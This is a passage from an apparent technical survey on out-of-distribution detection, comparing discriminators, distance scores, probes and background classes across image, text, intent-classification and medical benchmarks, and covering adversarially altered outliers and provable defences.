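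Liznerski and colleagues didn't name the outliers. In their tests, where one class is familiar and the others are anomalies, they compared each image with "a photo of a ship", for example, and "a photo of something". If u is the image's feature list and v₁ and v₂ are those of the two phrases, all scaled to length 1, the probability that the image is familiar is

σ(100 · (u·v₁ − u·v₂)) = σ(w·u), with w = 100(v₁ − v₂).

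This is the formula for a linear discriminator with no offset, except that the weights come from two phrases instead of training examples. If the image's similarities to the two phrases are 0.27 and 0.24, the difference of 0.03 gives a probability of 95%. It is hard to say whether this is a separate detector or the model's own signal, because the same calculation would classify the image if the second phrase named another class.

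The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP as a discriminator on familiar images and the outlier collections from their earlier tests. The table gives AUROC.

| Familiar class comes from | Discriminator from scratch | CLIP without training | CLIP fine-tuned as a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 200 bird species | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
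| 47 kinds of texture | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Ten kinds of clothing | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

Pretrained features help most when the familiar inputs resemble the pretraining data. On birds, CLIP without fine-tuning beat a discriminator trained on thousands of outliers by 13 points, and fine-tuning added very little. On handwritten digits, CLIP without fine-tuning was only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised its AUROC to 96.0%, but a small discriminator trained from scratch on digits and letters still did better.

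### Outliers already in the pretraining data

The test outliers in these results may not have been new to the models. The full ImageNet collection almost certainly includes every kind of object in CIFAR-10, and the captioned images used to train CLIP must include many ships, frogs and birds. The detector has no labels marking these as outliers, but its features already represent them well.

Liznerski and colleagues call using pretrained models in such tests at least questionable, because good results may not carry over to other data. For this reason, they left methods pretrained on ImageNet out of their ImageNet comparison. They defend CLIP by citing its developers' finding that overlap between the pretraining data and common test sets made little difference on average. But removing the overlapping images would still leave other photographs of the same kinds of objects in the pretraining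 data.

Whether this matters depends on the outliers a system will receive. Users of a photo classifier mostly send it photos of ordinary things that also appear on the web, so a detector can fairly benefit from pretraining on them. The benchmarks are less informative about inputs such as scans of a new disease.

Fort and colleagues ran one test that was closer to the second case. The familiar data were short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of unlabelled sequences, none of them from the 60 outlier classes, then fine-tuned it to classify sequences from the ten familiar classes.

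The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network without pretraining. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 65.8% to 73.5%. Pretraining therefore seems to help even with classes it didn't include, although the change of network design may account for some of the gain. Detection was still much worse than on photographs. Training a small classifier on one sequence from each test class raised the AUROC to 84.4%, and using 100 sequences per class raised it to about 88%, but these classes were then no longer unseen.

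### Near and far shifts in text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches for language models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model to summarize BBC news articles. The near outliers were articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and Newsroom, a collection covering 38 news publications. The far outliers were Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat dialogues.

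The uncertainty score was perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words it writes. If it gives every word a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4. The other detectors used the model's features, averaged over the words of either the input article or the generated summary.

The discriminator was a linear layer trained on 10,000 BBC articles and 10,000 pages of general web text, so its outliers did not come from the test collections. Ren and colleagues also used this web text in a distance score, the relative Mahalanobis distance:

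RMD(z) = MD_in(z) − MD_web(z).

Each term is a squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of one source. If the features of both sources are normally distributed, each distance equals −2 times a log density, apart from a constant. Their difference is −2 times the log of the density ratio, which is what a discriminator learns. Ren and colleagues show that if both sources also have the same covariance matrix, the terms quadratic in the features cancel and the score becomes a linear layer.

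When the two covariances differ, the score can separate inputs that a linear layer cannot. On the example line, the familiar inputs have a variance of 5 and the uniform outliers a variance of 75, both around 0. The score is x²/5 − x²/75, which is 0 at 0, 11.9 at +8 and 18.7 at −10. This ranks the three points correctly, whereas a linear layer learns nothing from the same data.

| Detector | Uses web text | AUROC, CNN and Daily Mail (near) | AUROC, Newsroom (near) | Mean of the three far sets |
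|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | 42.4% | 66.5% | 85.3% |
| Perplexity, average of ten dropout runs | no | 49.7% | 77.4% | 96.0% |
| Mahalanobis, input | no | 65.1% | 79.9% | 98.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | yes | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Linear layer, input | yes | 99.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis, output | no | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | yes | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
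| Linear layer, output | yes | 98.9% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

All the feature-based detectors found the far outliers easily. Perplexity did worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to be more confident on them than on BBC articles. The model often failed by producing the summary "All images are copyrighted", probably a stock phrase that it could write with great confidence.

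The linear layer outperforms the relative Mahalanobis distance on these articles, perhaps partly because it recognizes the BBC's house style. All the familiar articles come from the BBC, so any feature typical of its pages separates them from the rest. Extra data can't explain the difference, since both methods used the same web text.

A user may instead need to know which summaries will be poor. On a scale where 1 is best, human raters gave the model's summaries an average of 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for dialogues. The linear layer gave near and far outliers similar scores. The relative Mahalanobis distance placed near outliers between familiar inputs and far outliers, so it was better at predicting which summaries would be poor.

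In English-to-French translation, the linear layer and the relative Mahalanobis distance were closer, with AUROCs on input features of 86% and 84%, averaged over nine test sets. The plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 69% on the same features, and perplexity averaged 48%. Both methods that used web text did worse than guessing on legal texts. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, and the model translated them best, so accepting them may do little harm.

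### Stronger scores without outliers

The gap between the linear layer and the plain distance score doesn't prove that outliers are necessary. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated most of these tests and found a weakness in averaging the features over a text's words. Suppose every familiar text has two words, with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every outlier has two words, with features (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't tell the texts apart.

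Their method, AP-OOD, learns several weighted averages that emphasize different words, then measures how far those averages are from the corresponding ones for the training data. Trained without outliers, it reached an AUROC on input features of 97.5% for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 98.5% for Newsroom, compared with 69.0% and 86.4% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD came close to the earlier linear layer's 99.7% on CNN and Daily Mail and exceeded its 95.9% on Newsroom, although the two papers didn't use identical training data.

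AP-OOD can also use outliers, with the same radial output, exp(−d²), as Liznerski and colleagues' discriminator. Its AUROC rose as Hofmann and colleagues added up to 10,000 web texts as outliers, and it stayed above a linear classifier's throughout.

The two studies disagree about how well perplexity detects unfamiliar inputs in translation. Over the eight test sets they shared, it averaged 72% for Hofmann and colleagues and 46% for Ren and colleagues. On texts about information technology, the figures were 91% and 34%. Hofmann and colleagues explain their good result by noting that a sentence has few correct translations, while an article has many good summaries, so low confidence is less likely to reflect ambiguity in translation than in summarization. This explanation fits their own results but not those of Ren and colleagues. One group trained its translation model for 100,000 steps and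 the other for two million, so perplexity's performance may depend heavily on how a model was trained.

### Probes on large language models

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to reject prompts outside a service's purpose before the model starts to answer. They left the language model unchanged, chose the layer where a probe best separated familiar prompts from sample outliers, and set the threshold to reject about 5% of familiar prompts. The probe added 1.5% to the time the model needed to process a prompt.

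With the model Llama 2 and film reviews as the familiar texts, the probe's AUROC was 100%, compared with 99.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, 64% for the top probability and 56% for the energy score. With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than the probe. The probe was clearly ahead only on requests to assistants with fixed request types, where the outliers are much closer to the familiar data.

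Probes transferred less reliably to a new kind of outlier. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a probe to separate newsgroup posts from short factual questions, then tested it on sentence pairs from a logic task. Its AUROC averaged 75%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. The Mahalanobis distance in the same layer reached 84% and varied by only two points. On bank customers' requests, the probe scored 45% in the transfer tests but 96% in the paper's main comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

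A higher AUROC did not mean that a detector caught more outliers at the chosen threshold. On the sentence pairs, the probe caught 40% of the outliers and the Mahalanobis distance caught none. This can happen if slightly more than 5% of the newsgroup posts have a larger Mahalanobis distance than every outlier.

The probe's narrowness was useful in another test, in which a language model reworded bank requests without changing their meaning. The Mahalanobis distance flagged all the reworded requests, while a probe trained with newsgroup posts as outliers flagged 13%. These flags are false alarms if the service can answer a reworded request as well as the original.

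Detectors can also score well by relying on text length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) adapted a published detection score to prompts and measured an AUROC of 92% on spam messages. When the comparison included only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 53%. Spam is only partly unfamiliar input, but the same problem could affect any test in which familiar and unfamiliar texts differ in length.

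Saghir also compared a linear classifier with a distance score on the same nine features, using length-matched hateful messages as the outliers. The classifier's AUROC was 64% and the distance score's was 44%. The outliers' average was further from the reference point, but the outliers were packed more tightly around that average. For example, familiar inputs centred on the reference point with a variance of 4 have a mean squared distance of 4 from it, while outliers centred one unit away with a variance of 1 have a mean squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. On comments from a new source, the classifier's AUROC fell to 56%, not clearly better than guessing, and the distance score's was 47%.

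Other researchers train probes to recognize what was missing from a language model's pretraining data, rather than what falls outside a particular task. In *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025), the unfamiliar examples were documents about distinctive events, new films and scientific papers that appeared after the model's release. A classifier trained on these examples may learn to recognize recent topics as well as the model's lack of knowledge.

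*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing real names with invented ones. Probes trained on one group of people, such as writers, reached an AUROC of 98.5% to 99.8% on another, such as musicians. A label-free score based on the spread of the model's activations also separated known from invented names in every category. The probes transferred least well to and from cities, the only category with a differently worded prompt.

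## Tests in dialogue systems and disease recognition

In most of the tests so far, researchers took their outliers from another dataset. In dialogue systems and disease recognition, outliers arise in normal use, when a user asks an assistant for something it doesn't support or a patient has a disease the classifier wasn't trained on. These outliers can look very much like familiar inputs, but developers can often collect some of them in advance.

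### Requests an assistant can't handle

A dialogue system sorts each request into one of its intents, such as transferring money or checking a balance. Developers call a request that fits none of them out-of-scope. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) published a dataset for testing such systems, known as CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Crowd workers wrote its 22,500 requests for 150 intents and its 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

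They compared a threshold on the classifier's top probability, a background class, and a discriminator that screens each request before a classifier picks the intent. In the table, recall is the share of 1,000 out-of-scope test requests that the system caught. All results are for BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the requests.

| Scheme | Out-of-scope requests in training | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope accuracy |
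|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 52.3% | 96.2% |
| Background class | 100 | 40.3% | 96.9% |
| Background class | 250 | 59.2% | 96.7% |
| Discriminator, fewer in-scope requests | 250 | 46.5% | 94.4% |
| Discriminator, Wikipedia sentences added | 250 | 40.4% | 96.0% |

The threshold beat a background class trained on 100 outliers, but Larson and colleagues also used outliers to set the threshold. They chose the value that worked best on validation data, which included 100 out-of-scope requests. A team with no such requests would have to guess the threshold or set it from in-scope data alone.

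Both discriminators were trained on 250 out-of-scope requests, so they should be compared with the background class trained on the same 250. The background class had better recall and better in-scope accuracy, so changing the discriminator's threshold could not have closed the gap. The first discriminator probably did worse in part because it was trained on only 1,000 of the 15,000 in-scope training requests. Larson and colleagues cut the number to reduce the imbalance, which still left four in-scope requests for every out-of-scope one. The discriminator therefore had about seven examples of each supported intent, while the classifier with the background class had 100.

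The second discriminator kept all 15,000 in-scope requests and balanced them with 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia. In-scope accuracy recovered, but recall fell by six points. More than 98% of its outliers were now encyclopedia sentences, which a network can probably recognize by style without learning which requests the assistant supports. Recognizing style doesn't help with "create a contact labeled mom", which is out of scope but worded like any other command. The added sentences raised recall for three simpler classifiers but lowered it for BERT and for a network that used pretrained sentence embeddings (from 52.8% to 32.4%), perhaps because pretrained features make differences in style especially easy to find.

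The ratio of in-scope examples to outliers in the training data also mattered, as the formula for the background class predicts. When Larson and colleagues halved the in-scope training data and kept the same 100 outliers, the background class caught more out-of-scope requests with all seven classifiers they tested, but in-scope accuracy dropped with all of them. The gain in out-of-scope requests caught was under one point for BERT and almost ten for Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants.

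### Near and far requests

Most of the benchmark's out-of-scope requests are easy for an assistant that covers only one subject. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked 100 of them and found four about banking and none about credit cards. To get harder ones, they removed five of the 15 banking intents, choosing those that resembled the remaining ten. For example, asking when a bill is due became out of scope, while asking for its amount stayed in scope.

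These intent-classification tests used a softmax threshold and no training outliers. With five training examples per intent, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, caught 97.0% of the original out-of-scope requests but only 78.4% of the near ones. Shared words did not fully explain the confusion. Hiding the most common shared words left little more than "what day" and "my water" in one request, but RoBERTa still assigned it to the bill-balance intent with 84% confidence. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which detects outliers from a language model's internal features, also reports that near requests are much harder to detect than far ones.

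Training on outliers can reverse this order. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, tested methods for IBM's assistant platform on eight public datasets. They removed some intents from each dataset and used requests for those intents as outliers in both training and testing. A background class caught 92.8% of these near requests but only 32.7% of far ones, because far requests were mostly absent from training.

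Their own method discounts the classifier's confidence for unfamiliar requests. The discount depends on the distance to the nearest training example in a space of sentence embeddings, and is larger if that example is an outlier. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a distance of 0.8 give a final score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18, just below the platform's default threshold of 0.2. Like the product score s2, the final score is high only for requests that are both familiar and clearly classified. This method caught 80.8% of near requests and 71.4% of far ones.

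The next table compares the methods across all the datasets and across three that contain messages from real chatbot users. The in-or-out stage uses only the distance rule, so it is a simpler detector than a trained neural discriminator.

| Method | All: recall | All: in-scope accuracy | Real users: recall | Real users: in-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-or-out stage | 74.2% | 86.9% | 38.4% | 72.7% |
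| Background class | 64.8% | 90.4% | 41.2% | 74.7% |
| Confidence threshold | 65.2% | 85.9% | 43.7% | 75.1% |
| Discounted confidence | 79.3% | 86.4% | 54.9% | 69.4% |

The in-or-out stage did well overall but caught the fewest outliers among real users' messages. Its AUROC on those messages was higher than the classifier's confidence achieved (81.4% against 77.0%), so it ranked them better, though its threshold was probably no better. The discounted score caught the most outliers in both settings but lowered in-scope accuracy by several points with real users.

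### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

A background class does little better on CLINC150 now than it did in 2019. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa with a background class. It caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope requests and had an in-scope accuracy of 96.0%, almost the same as BERT's results with 250 outliers. They also gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model, the list of intents and let it answer "out of scope". Without any training examples, it caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, but its in-scope accuracy was only 89.2%.

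Language models do not always have this advantage. In a test on conversations between several people, *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that two BERT-type models were the best at detecting out-of-scope requests but the worst at classifying in-scope ones. The language models detected out-of-scope requests better when they had fewer intents to choose from.

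A carefully tuned threshold can still beat a background class. In *AutoIntent*, Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues (2025) compared their software, which tunes a threshold automatically, with two toolkits that used a background class. F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged requests that are truly out of scope, was 76.8% for their software and 48.5% and 40.7% for the toolkits. The toolkits also used different text features and classifiers from their software, so the threshold may account for only part of the difference.

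Other researchers avoid collecting outliers. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trains a background class on general questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and on artificial outliers made by averaging the embeddings of requests for two different intents. It sets the threshold using only in-scope requests. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use no outliers in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*. Their detector groups each intent's training requests into two clusters and accepts a new request only if it falls within the boundary of at least one cluster.

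An earlier comparison suggests that such boundaries can work better than artificial outliers. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) treated a quarter of the CLINC150 intents as known and the rest as out of scope. A fixed softmax threshold of 0.5 had an F1 of 59.3%. A background class trained on general questions and artificial outliers reached 90.3%, and a method that learned a boundary around each intent without outliers reached 93.2%. On programming questions, the background class scored 52.2% and the boundary method 92.7%. The paper's own method scored higher still, but the paper describes using the removed intents as out-of-scope examples during development, so the method may have already seen those test outliers.

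Xu and colleagues also report that F1 fell for every method as the number of known intents grew, which they attribute to more overlap in meaning. Part of the drop may instead come from the smaller share of out-of-scope requests in the test set. In the setup of Zawbaa and colleagues, the test set has 1,140 in-scope and 4,560 out-of-scope requests when a quarter of the intents are known, but roughly 3,400 and 2,300 when three-quarters are known. If a detector caught 90% of outliers and wrongly flagged 10% of in-scope requests in both cases, its F1 would still fall from 93.5% to about 88%.

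### Queries from a system in use

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, worked on a system that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. They labelled 6,492 real requests to test it. A small classifier handles familiar requests, meaning those whose features in the classifier can be reconstructed well from the features of the training data. The rest go to a larger language model, which either picks one of the classifier's top three intents or rejects all three.

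The team fine-tuned this language model to reject requests without collecting any outliers. For each in-scope training request, they made one example that offered the classifier's top three intents and another that offered three wrong intents and had "out of scope" as the right answer. When the language model handled every request, this training raised its out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and its in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. However, only 50.8% of the requests it flagged were out of scope.

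Sending every request to the fine-tuned language model gave an overall F1 of 85.0%. Sending only those with high uncertainty scores gave 85.2% to 85.7%, depending on the threshold. The classifier's own uncertainty was therefore good enough for deciding when the more expensive model was needed, even though it wasn't used to make the final decision.

### Photographs of diseased apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, by Devesh Shah, tests six approaches on a classifier that labels apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The methods that train on outliers used 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from three other collections. The table gives AUROC for each and accuracy averaged over the five leaf classes. The energy score appears with and without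 fine-tuning.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Leaf accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Unlabelled mixture of leaves and outliers | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 91.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
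| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Added outlier output | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Shah names energy fine-tuning as the best practical method and treats the added output as an upper bound, leaving it out of the ranking. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning also used the same 1,600 labelled outliers. The added output's real disadvantage is that it requires retraining the classifier. Each of the classifier's six outputs gives a separate yes-or-no probability, so the added sixth output is in effect a discriminator that shares a network with the disease classifier.

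Near-perfect detection here is weak evidence of performance on harder outliers. The test images all came from other collections, and even the flowers look quite different from close-up photographs of apple leaves. Shah lists leaves from other crops among the inputs an orchard system would receive, but the tests included none.

Among the methods that started from the existing classifier, energy fine-tuning came first, partly because it trained the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores. In one example, the original classifier was almost certain that a flower had a particular leaf disease. After fine-tuning, the energy was −9.4 for a diseased leaf and −1.4 for the flower. Shah uses the energy score with its sign reversed, so the lower value means the leaf is more familiar.

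Fine-tuning also changed the features. When Shah scored images by their distance to the nearest training leaves in feature space, the AUROC on flowers rose from 81% before fine-tuning to 98% after. So even before fine-tuning, the features contained useful information that the softmax score missed. How badly the softmax score did is less certain, because the paper gives its AUROC on flowers as 41.5% in one place and 58% in another.

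Replacing softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs raised the AUROC on flowers by 38 points without using any outliers. Unlike softmax probabilities, these outputs can all be low at once. They are an easy first step for a team that has no outliers, although one dataset is limited evidence.

### Skin conditions missing from the training data

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran a harder medical test. The familiar data were photographs of 26 common skin conditions, and the outliers were photographs of 199 rare ones. Both came from the same clinics, so a detector could not rely on differences between datasets. The researchers divided the rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing.

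Their method gives every rare training condition its own class and adds up the probabilities of those classes to get the outlier score. A second loss, with an adjustable weight, trains the same sums to separate common conditions from rare ones.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
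| Outlier Exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One background class | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| A class for each rare condition | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, in-or-out loss with weight 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| The same, in-or-out loss with weight 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% |

A single background class has to cover dozens of unrelated conditions. Roy and colleagues argue that splitting it into its rare classes simplifies the boundaries and makes the features richer. In theory, the split shouldn't matter, because the ideal probabilities of the rare classes add up to the ideal probability of one background class. The gain must therefore come from what a real network learns with the additional labels.

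The in-or-out loss doesn't change the ideal output either, because the correct class probabilities already minimize it. But giving it the same weight as the class loss made detection worse than the softmax score and cut accuracy to 50.5%. Roy and colleagues liken a very high weight to training only a binary classifier. The result suggests that letting the binary task dominate a shared network can do harm, but they did not test a discriminator with a separate network.

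AUROC rose as training included a greater variety of outliers, from 73.1% with 17 rare conditions to 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. AUROC was still rising at 68 conditions, which suggests that adding more would help further.

Even the best single network correctly ordered only about four in five pairs of common and rare cases. An ensemble of five networks with different pretraining correctly ordered 83.0%. These results are far below those on the apple leaves, although Roy and colleagues had outliers that were much more relevant to the task.

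### Practical costs

Collecting good outliers takes more work than collecting arbitrary unfamiliar text or photographs. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the requests were out of scope. At that rate, a team needs about 1,450 requests to get 1,000 usable ones, and someone who knows all 150 intents has to check them. Labelling rare skin conditions is even harder because it requires dermatologists.

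The collection of outliers also goes out of date. If a bank adds support for disputing a charge, the team has to remove requests about disputes from its outliers and retrain any background class or discriminator that used them. An ordinary classifier also needs retraining for the new intent, but there are no outliers to re-sort. Rodrigues and Vas show how rigid trained classifiers are by training RoBERTa on 75 intents and testing it on 75 others. It scored 0% because it could output only the old labels, while Claude reached 93.9% once it had the new list.

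A second model needs extra time and memory, but the amounts can be small. The platform described by Qian and colleagues has more than 100,000 customer-specific models in use. It has to train a detector within a minute and finish all language processing for each request, including detection, within ten milliseconds. Their detector usually trained within 30 seconds and took up less than 70 megabytes. A large language model is much slower. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 981 milliseconds per request for Claude and 2.4 for RoBERTa, and Claude cost $0.25 per thousand requests.

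Training on outliers can also be unstable. Shah found that Outlier Exposure did not train reliably from scratch on about 10,000 leaf photographs, and that too high a learning rate made the classifier unsure about familiar leaves as well. The method that used an unlabelled mixture was less stable. In early runs, one penalty grew until it dominated the loss, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty, which the original method does not do.

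Readers can easily miss a loss of task accuracy when a paper reports only detection. Roy and colleagues compared their method with a classifier that had one background class. With three of the four kinds of pretraining they tried, their method detected rare conditions better but classified common conditions less accurately, by 2.3 to 5.3 points. They had selected the version of each network with the best detection, and accuracy peaked at a different stage of training.

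How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how common outliers are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Larson and colleagues consider a missed outlier worse for an assistant, because the user gets a completely wrong answer, while a false alarm only makes the user try again. If both mistakes count equally, the results of Rodrigues and Vas favour Claude over RoBERTa once more than about 20% of requests are out of scope. In one of the chatbot datasets that Zaera and colleagues used, 68% of requests were out of scope.

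## Inputs far from the data or altered on purpose

Every result so far is an average over inputs that researchers collected without trying to defeat the detector. A detector with a good average can still fail almost every time on inputs extremely far from the training data, and on outliers that someone has altered slightly to make them look familiar.

### Growing confidence far from the data

In the example on a line, the ideal classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from ReLU units behave this way in almost every direction. Many image classifiers consist of these units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

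Every logit is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and a straight path can't enter the same region twice. An input that moves outward in a straight line therefore eventually reaches a region it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate becomes the largest, its lead over the others keeps growing, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

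For example, if two logits at distance t are 2t + 1 and t + 3, the first class gets a probability of 88% at t = 4 and 99.97% at t = 10. Confidence doesn't approach 100% in a direction where classes tie for the highest growth rate, but ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a tie. If all the logits are divided by a constant, which is one of ODIN's two adjustments, confidence still approaches 100%, but at larger distances.

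Other uncertainty scores behave differently as an input moves farther from the data. The energy score rises without limit if at least one logit keeps rising, which makes the input look familiar. If every logit keeps falling, the score falls without limit and the input looks unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance flags the input because it keeps growing as long as the features keep changing.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor to see how large it had to be before a classifier became highly confident. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier typically reached 99.9% confidence at a factor of about 8. Most of the multiplied images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers forced those values back into it, 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

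### Low confidence near the data

Lee and colleagues used the confidence loss with outliers generated close to the familiar data, and hoped that confidence would also be low farther away. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two familiar classes in a plane, centred on (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and training outliers packed around them. The test outliers could fall anywhere in a square from −50 to 50 on both axes.

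The classifier was highly confident on many of the distant test points. When Vernekar and colleagues instead gave the training outliers their own reject class, also called a background class, the network assigned the distant points to that class.

Far from the training data, a two-class classifier stays unsure only if both logits change at exactly the same rate in every outer region, and training on outliers near the data doesn't enforce that. With a reject class, the reject logit only needs to have the highest rate. The classifier then becomes overconfident too, but it correctly rejects the input.

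Vernekar and colleagues can't guarantee that training will produce this result, which depends on how well the outliers surround the familiar data. Lee and colleagues had found that a reject class worked worse than the confidence loss, possibly because their generated outliers left gaps. A similar generator that Vernekar and colleagues trained covered only part of the edge of the familiar data. When the training outliers filled the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

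### A discriminator made of the same units

A discriminator built from ReLU units has the same problem. Its single logit also changes at a constant rate far from the data, so its output usually approaches 0% or 100%. Ordinary training doesn't determine which one it approaches in a direction with no training outliers.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) controls the discriminator's output far from the data by requiring every weight in its last layer to be negative. The ReLU units that feed this layer never output less than zero, so each can only lower the logit. If any unit's output keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, the discriminator's output falls to 0%.

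The output falls to zero far from the data only if at least one unit keeps growing. On a line with training outliers only around +8, a discriminator may need just one unit, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With a weight of −1 on that unit and an offset of 5, the discriminator's output is 99.3% at 0 and 4.7% at +8, but it is also 99.3% at −10, where the unit is off. A network with many units is less likely to have such a direction. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which the output would stay high, and it eventually fell to zero in all 100 that they examined.

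### Small changes that make an outlier look familiar

An outlier can also pass as familiar after a change that a person would hardly notice, because a network's output depends on every number in the image. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-sized image is changed slightly, and each change raises a discriminator's logit by 0.001. Together the changes raise the logit by about 3.1, enough to move the discriminator's output from 10% to 71%. Uncertainty scores have the same weakness because they also depend on every pixel.

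Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers doesn't stop it from being confident about altered ones, since the loss controls the output on the training images and not on every slightly different version of them. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about noise images. Its AUROC was 100% on new noise, but 3% on noise that they had altered to raise its confidence. Training on the altered version of each noise image that raised confidence the most increased AUROC on altered noise to 99.9%. Neither kind of training helped with unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, where AUROC stayed between 85% and 86%.

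Unfamiliar photographs are just as easy to alter so that a detector takes them for familiar ones. Meinke and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 fell from 91.1% to 0.9%.

Discriminators fail in the same way. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested the CLIP-based detector of Liznerski and colleagues on 11 datasets, altering both the familiar images and the outliers. The detector's average AUROC fell from 86.5% to 0.3%. Stronger pretrained features didn't help an uncertainty score either. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 99.5% to 0.0%.

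Researchers can easily overestimate a defence by testing it too weakly. Meinke and colleagues retested two methods whose developers had reported almost perfect detection of altered outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, both methods had an AUROC of 0.2%, even though the new test allowed smaller changes than the methods were trained to withstand.

### A discriminator with a proven limit

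A proof avoids this problem because it covers every allowed change, including those that no test has found. ProoD, the method that Meinke and colleagues propose, combines a classifier with a separate discriminator. It computes the probability of class y as

p(y|x) = p(in|x) p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K,

where p(in|x) is the discriminator's output, p(y|x, in) is the classifier's and K is the number of classes. Outlier Exposure has the same formula as its theoretical optimum, but here the developers build it in. Because p(y|x, in) can't exceed 1, the top probability is at most

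1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(in|x).

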